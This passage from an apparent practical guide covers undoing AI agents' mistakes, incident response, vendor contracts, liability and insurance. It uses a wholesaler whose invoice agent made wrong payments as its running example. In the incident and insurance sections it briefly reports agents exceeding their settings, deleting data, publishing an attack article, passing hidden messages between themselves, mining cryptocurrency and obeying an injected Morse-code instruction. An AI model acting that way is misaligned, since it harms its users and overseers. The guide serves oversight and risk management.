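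In a test on τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4.1, an older model, the researchers made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted effects behind. Most other methods completed 0% to 7%, but a simpler one that returns to a saved checkpoint completed 16 tasks, so Atomix had no clear advantage over it in recovery. Atomix's advantage is with actions that restoring a checkpoint can't undo. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that shouldn't have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

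That result depends on someone labelling each action correctly. If a transfer is mislabelled as reversible, Atomix sends the money at once. Other people can also see a reversible change before the software reverses it. Some reversals fail, and Atomix reports those to a person.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps local changes in a shadow copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, then checks the whole series of actions before releasing anything. This can catch an agent that reads a password in a log, summarises the log and posts the summary to colleagues, even though each step looks harmless. Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 test cases, compared with 14 for methods modelled on existing defences. The researchers designed the cases around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it would probably do less well on other cases.

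Some database companies offer branches, separate versions of a database that share all the unchanged data. An agent can work on a branch until someone merges or discards it. According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents at Neon, a database host, created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often. *BranchBench* (2026) found that this heavy use of branches pushes existing designs to their limits, and *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that many systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch. If the wholesaler created one branch a day, a minute's wait would hardly matter. Merging the branch is harder, because clerks will have changed the live records in the meantime.

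A customer shouldn't expect a rented agent to include any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some way of rolling back in only 27, and a way to undo outside effects such as payments in even fewer.

### Responding to an incident

The wholesaler has found 14 duplicates and needs to act before the agent creates more. The response has five steps:

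1. **Stop the running work.** The IT manager presses stop in the vendor's console and cancels any tasks that are waiting. Telling the agent to stop in a message isn't enough. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** This is a separate act. The IT manager disables the agent's accounts in the accounting system and the mailbox, and cancels any refresh tokens. If the vendor's console doesn't respond, this step comes first.
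3. **Find what changed.** Before repairing anything, someone saves copies of the logs, the agent's instructions and any notes it keeps between tasks. The accounting log then gives a list of every change since Monday. If the agent might have disclosed something, the list should also include what it read and sent.
4. **Restore.** Nine of the 14 duplicate payments are still waiting for release, so a clerk deletes them. The other five have gone out, at an average of $1,200, so the wholesaler has to recover about $6,000 from suppliers. A clerk also reverses the duplicate ledger entries.
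5. **Decide whether to resume.** A named person decides, using conditions that the wholesaler wrote down beforehand. The cause should be fixed, every change since Monday accounted for, and the failed invoices added to the test cases. The agent then gets a new credential and restarts with drafts only.

The first two steps may not stop everything the agent started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a company that cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the program exit, but another system has already accepted a message from the task and can still act on it. In three of the paper's test runs, cancelling the task or withdrawing its authority did not stop an action already scheduled. The action failed only when the receiving system also blocked it. At the wholesaler, disabling the agent's account doesn't withdraw the payments it has already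 prepared, so the finance manager has to hold them until a clerk has checked them.

Restoring also takes care, because loading Sunday night's backup would erase three days of the clerks' work along with the duplicates. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone had edited after the agent did. Restoring the whole file erased the later edits every time. Merging the versions kept them when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left the decision to a person when both edits were on the same line.

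They also tested a safer way to repair a database that restores the old value only if the record still contains what the agent wrote. If a clerk has already corrected two of the 14 duplicate entries, the wholesaler's program should reverse the other 12 and leave those two for her to check. A full restore makes more sense when the agent has destroyed so much that losing the clerks' recent work would do less harm.

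OpenAI recommends limiting automatic responses to narrow actions the company has approved in advance. The wholesaler could let an alarm on the decoy login disable the agent's account at any hour, but a person should decide which entries to reverse.

### When the vendor runs the agent

With a vendor-hosted agent, the wholesaler can carry out only part of each step alone:

| Step | What the wholesaler can do alone | What it needs from the vendor |
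|---|---|---|
| Stop | Press stop in the vendor's console | Confirmation that queued, scheduled and delegated work has stopped |
| Revoke | Disable the agent's accounts in its own systems | Deletion of stored tokens, and a list of everything they could reach |
| Find what changed | Search its accounting and mail logs | The instructions, tool results and software version for each task |
| Restore | Repair its own records | Removal of harmful notes from the agent's memory, or a return to the old harness |
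| Resume | Decide, and issue a new credential | The cause of the fault, and evidence of the repair |

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) divides the work similarly. The organisation using the AI disables the affected application and coordinates with the provider, which may have to withdraw access or restrict what the agent can do.

The vendor's logs are the most urgent item, because the vendor may delete them before a supplier's monthly statement shows a duplicate. The wholesaler should make a weekly export of whatever logs the product allows, and ask the vendor to preserve the rest as soon as the wholesaler suspects a problem.

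The vendor may also be unable to prove that everything has stopped. Zhu and Wang's method classifies activity as stopped, still active, or indeterminate. If a provider supplies no evidence, the result is indeterminate, however much time has passed. The wholesaler can apply the same rule by keeping the agent's accounts disabled until the vendor shows what happened to every task that was running or waiting on Thursday morning.

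## Contracts, legal responsibility and insurance

When the wholesaler asks for logs, or for proof that every task has stopped, the vendor only has to provide what the contract requires. The contract also determines who pays for damage, but it can't prevent it. If a clause forbids the agent from changing bank details but the accounting system allows it, the agent can still do so, and the clause only gives the wholesaler a claim for money afterwards.

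A customer without such a claim depends on the vendor's goodwill. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lemkin's refund after the Replit deletion was at the chief executive's discretion.

### What standard terms offer

Vendors' published terms mostly leave the risk with the customer:

- OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover its agentic features. The customer is "responsible for actions they take" and for supervising them.
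- Under Vercel's *Terms of Service*, customers of this web-hosting company agree to be "legally bound by the actions taken on your behalf" by its AI features.
- Under GitLab's *AI Functionality Terms*, customers of this software-development platform accept that the AI's actions "may be unreliable, insecure, inaccurate, or offensive".
- For a preview of its console, the payments company Stripe (2026) requires users to "independently verify all proposed actions before execution". At ten actions per invoice, the wholesaler would have to verify 1,900 a day.

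Vercel's reason, given in its *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026), is that customers choose the AI's settings and permissions. That's fair while the AI stays within them, but an AI can exceed its settings, as Claude did in Michael and Roesner's tests. Vercel's customers accept actions taken "in accordance with your settings", so they could argue that other actions don't bind them. But in the same terms, Vercel rejects responsibility for any loss from the AI's actions on the customer's behalf. The wholesaler should ask for a clear rule that the vendor pays when its agent exceeds the agreed settings.

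The labels "beta", "preview" and "AI indemnity" are worth checking before signing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less. An AI indemnity is a promise to cover claims by outsiders. OpenAI's and GitLab's indemnities for AI output concern intellectual property, so they wouldn't cover an agent's payment to the wrong supplier.

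### Terms to negotiate

Mayer Brown suggests that each party should be responsible for what it controls. Its advice concerns integrators, but the principle also suits a rented agent. The wholesaler would be responsible for the permissions it grants, and the vendor for the harness, the standing instructions and the choice of model.

| Term | What the wholesaler could ask for |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The task scope attached to the contract, with the vendor liable if its software takes the agent outside it |
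| The wholesaler's policies | The vendor puts them in the agent's instructions and doesn't contradict them in its own |
| Changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, harness or tool, and fixed contract terms for the period already paid for |
| Logs | Instructions, tool calls, approvals and version numbers for 13 months, including after the contract ends |
| Tests | Written permission to use planted instructions and decoy logins |
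| Incident notice | Within 24 hours of suspecting a problem, with a list of the affected records and credentials |
| Data restoration | Help within four hours, at the vendor's expense if its software caused the damage |
| Liability | A higher cap for wrong payments and damaged data, with repair costs counted as direct loss |
| Model provider | The vendor is as responsible for the provider's failures as for its own |

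A vendor can promise a result on a test, but it can't honestly promise that a model will always follow the wholesaler's policies. Mayer Brown recommends acceptance tests based on statistical performance over an agreed set of cases, so the contract could use the pass marks from the wholesaler's own trial. A vendor will want relief if the customer caused the failure, for example by supplying bad data. Mayer Brown would make that relief depend on prompt notice and an analysis showing that the customer was the cause.

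A contract's definitions can give the customer responsibilities that are easy to miss. The *Master Services Agreement* of Cognition, which sells a coding agent, defines "Output" to include actions. If a contract with that definition also makes the customer responsible for checking output, the customer has to check everything the agent does.

A vendor's promise to give notice of changes often covers less than it seems to. In its 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promised to tell customers about updates that materially reduced what the service could do. An update that makes an agent more capable and more inclined to work around obstacles may not meet that condition. The contract may change too. When Vercel revises its terms, the changes take effect as soon as it posts them or sends notice, and a customer who objects can only leave.

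Customers need explicit permission to test an agent because ordinary terms may forbid it. For example, customers of the payments platform BILL agree not to "work around any technical limitations" in its software (BILL, 2025). A test that tries to get an agent past its limits could break a rule like that.

A customer without logs of an agent's decisions will struggle to prove that the vendor's software was at fault, but those logs can also help an opponent. Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap, has warned that companies may have to hand them over in a lawsuit, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That's a reason to decide how long to keep them.

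Vercel makes backups but tells customers to keep their own, and it excludes liability for "loss or inaccuracy or corruption of data". A customer that accepts such an exclusion may get nothing for silent corruption, however high the liability cap is. The table treats repair costs as direct loss because contracts commonly exclude indirect loss, and a vendor could otherwise argue that three weeks of clerks' overtime is indirect.

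The model provider's failures are the hardest to cover by contract. GitLab accepts no responsibility for the availability or accuracy of outside model providers' services, and if the customer hosts the model, GitLab accepts no liability for the AI's actions (or at most $1,000 where the law forbids a full exclusion). The wholesaler has no contract with the provider, so it needs the vendor to accept liability for the provider's failures. The vendor may be able to recover little from the provider, though. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at 12 months' fees, with exceptions. Suppose the vendor pays its model provider $600,000 a year, and one faulty model costs 20 customers $60,000 each. The vendor owes $1.2 million and can recover at most half, so the wholesaler's protection also depends on whether the vendor can pay the rest.

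A firm spending $60,000 a year won't get all of this. It should probably press first for logs and for notice of incidents and changes, because these cost the vendor little.

### A $180,000 loss under a $60,000 cap

Suppose the wholesaler pays $60,000 a year, made up of $48,000 for 48,000 invoices and $12,000 for support. After an update to the harness, the agent puts the wrong supplier on 150 payments averaging $1,200. The accounting system checks that each payment has a matching order, but not that both name the same supplier. The batch totals are right, so the finance manager releases the payments, and $180,000 goes to the wrong companies.

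If none of it comes back, the wording of the cap makes a large difference:

| Cap | Most the vendor would owe | Left with the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months' fees | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Fees paid in the previous 12 months, when the contract is four months old | $20,000 | $160,000 |
| Six months' fees, the period Vercel uses | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| $1,000, as in Anthropic's beta terms | $1,000 | $179,000 |
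| Three times the annual fees, for wrong payments only | $180,000 | $0 |

These are maximum amounts. The wholesaler still has to show that the vendor broke a duty, and if the contract makes the customer responsible for the agent's actions, the wholesaler may recover nothing. The vendor will also say that the finance manager should have noticed. If a court blamed the wholesaler for 40% of the loss and reduced its damages to match, the claim would be $108,000, which the cap would limit to $60,000. At 70% blame, the claim would fall to $54,000, below the cap.

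Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the company replaced in 2025, the 12-month cap didn't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities. If OpenAI breached its security duties, the customer could claim for indirect losses, but the cap still applied.

The last row of the table shows what lawyers call a super cap, a higher limit for one category of loss. Vendors have reason to resist it, since one bad week could cost them three years' revenue from the customer. The wholesaler's own controls may protect it better than a super cap. For example, it could allow the agent to pay only existing suppliers. If those suppliers returned $150,000, the remaining $30,000 loss would fit under the ordinary cap.

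### Who answers to outsiders

A contract with the vendor doesn't bind suppliers, banks or anyone else. They will usually look to the wholesaler first.

The bank probably won't bear the loss. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains the US rules for business payments in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it, and here the finance manager did. A payments platform may set the same rule by contract. BILL's customers accept payment instructions that pass its security procedures "whether or not authorized", and BILL decides whether to try to recover the money.

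Paying the wrong company doesn't cancel a debt, so the wholesaler has to find another $180,000 for its suppliers while it pursues refunds. It is less certain who bears the loss when a thief has impersonated the supplier. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker had sent false payment instructions from a car dealer's email account. A US appeals court told the trial court to examine how careful both companies had been and divide the loss accordingly. People made the mistakes in that case, but a court could also examine how careful a company had been if its agent acted on a forged email.

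An agent may also commit its customer to a contract. If the invoice agent renewed the document-signing subscription, the wholesaler would have trouble arguing that the agent lacked authority. In law, only a person or organisation can act as another's agent, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Most US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract that no person has reviewed.

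These rules date from a time when programs followed fixed steps. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court decided whether one side had known of the mistake by examining what that side's programmer knew. This approach works badly for an AI agent because nobody writes out its decisions beforehand.

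The best-known decision about a company's AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. It still suggests that the wholesaler couldn't blame the agent if a supplier relied on a careless email the agent sent.

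Vendors may also be liable to people outside the contract. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California in 2024 let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

The law between customer and vendor is largely untested. Goodwin finds that US payment law doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Courts would have to decide case by case, based on what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. A precise task scope is therefore useful as evidence as well as a guide for testers.

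### Data protection and the EU AI Act

Supplier records often contain personal data, such as a sole trader's bank details. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company that decides why and how to use such data is the controller, and a company that handles it on the controller's instructions is a processor. The wholesaler would normally be the controller and the vendor its processor. IAPP reports that agents can make this distinction less clear because they make decisions with little human input.

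If a leak puts people at risk, the controller has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator. The processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", which is vaguer than the 24 hours in the wholesaler's list. The vendor's promises about storage may depend on the model provider. Anthropic, for example, may keep and review customers' data for models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it had agreed not to retain any.

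The EU AI Act calls a company that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, evaluating workers and judging people's creditworthiness. Matching invoices isn't on the list, but a firm that used an invoice-matching agent to rank its clerks could become subject to these duties. It might also take on the provider's duties if it had changed the system's purpose.

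Deployers of high-risk systems must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system
- make sure that the input data they control suits the purpose
- monitor the system, and report serious incidents
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A firm planning to use AI in these ways may want to recheck the dates, since they have already moved once. A broader duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they use began to apply on 2 February 2025.

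New EU product liability rules, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let individuals claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so they wouldn't help a wholesaler that had lost money.

### Insurance

The insurance policies that most firms hold are a poor fit for the $180,000 loss. General liability insurance mainly covers injury to other people and physical damage to their property. Cyber insurance often requires a security failure, and the agent used its own valid login. Crime insurance covers theft and some kinds of fraud, but nobody stole anything. Coverage depends on the exact wording of each policy, so the wholesaler should describe the loss to its broker and ask for a written answer about which policy would pay.

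The vendor's insurance may help the customer less than the policy limit suggests. Liability insurance pays what the vendor legally owes, and the contract caps that at $60,000, even if the policy limit is $5 million. The insurance does make it more likely that the vendor can pay the $60,000.

Some insurers are also excluding AI-related claims from ordinary policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and management liability, aimed at claims arising from any use of AI. A customer should look for such clauses at each renewal.

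Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025, Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that pays out if an AI system performs worse than it did at first, so it might never cover an agent that has always got one invoice in 200 wrong. The company behind the AIUC-1 certificate links its insurance for agents to that standard.

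### Insurance that pays on recorded breaches

Hua and colleagues proposed a different approach in October 2026. The vendor, not the customer, puts up the money, and a payout depends on a recorded breach instead of a proven loss. It works as follows:

1. The vendor declares a promise that a program can check, such as "no payment above $5,000". It also sets a fixed payout and deposits a reserve with a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the vendor can't alter.
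2. While the agent works, software in the harness records each tool call and approval. It regularly publishes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if someone changed the record.
3. A customer who suspects a breach files a claim with a deposit, which discourages baseless claims.
4. The vendor has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or the record doesn't match the published codes, it loses.
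5. The verifier's program checks the promise. If the agent broke it, the customer receives the payout and gets the deposit back.

The researchers tested this on recorded runs from three benchmarks. It detected a breach in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one (63.6%). The figure rose to 79.8% when they changed the harness in two of the benchmarks to record approvals and other details in a fixed format. It raised false alarms in about 7% of runs without a breach.

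The overall rates overstate how well the system works on customer service and office tasks. About 60% of the runs with breaches came from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection in which each attack has a known goal, and the system caught 93% of those runs. In the other two benchmarks, which cover customer service and office work, it caught 18% with the original records and 59% with the better ones. Three AI models decided which runs in these two benchmarks contained breaches, and people who checked 60 of the runs agreed with the models on 51.

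Hua and colleagues also applied the method to nine real incidents. They think that with suitable records it could have caught the Replit deletion, as well as a transfer of about $150,000 in cryptocurrency that an attacker triggered with a message in Morse code. Several others would have escaped it, wholly or in part:

- An agent whose code a software project had rejected published an article that the project's maintainer called a "hit piece". No program can decide whether an article is defamatory.
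- An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's home folder with a mistaken command. The system can check whether the user approved the command, but not which files it will delete.
- OpenAI agents passed messages to each other through a software repository they had permission to use. A list of approved destinations wouldn't have flagged this, though a promise that the agents would only read from the repository might have.
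- An agent from Alibaba diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The system would miss this if the agent did it inside a general command.

It could also have failed to cover the wholesaler's loss. Suppose the vendor had promised that every payment would go to an account in a supplier's record. All 150 payments went to such accounts, but they were the wrong suppliers' accounts, so the vendor would not have broken its promise. The wholesaler needed a promise that each payment would name the same supplier as its order, and someone would have had to think of that beforehand.

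Even with the right promise, the payout might not match the loss, because each promise pays at most once per session. If the payout was $10,000 and the payments were spread over three daily sessions, the wholesaler would get $30,000. It would normally have 30 days after a session to claim, so a supplier's monthly statement could arrive too late. One bad update could affect every customer at once, and if the reserve ran out, the remaining claims would go unpaid until someone added money. Hua and colleagues haven't worked out how large the reserves and payouts should be.

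The wholesaler can use two of these ideas without a blockchain. Its contract could set a fixed payment for each listed breach. The sum would need to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts may refuse to enforce a penalty. The contract could also require the vendor to prove that its software wasn't at fault if it can't produce the log of a disputed action within three days.
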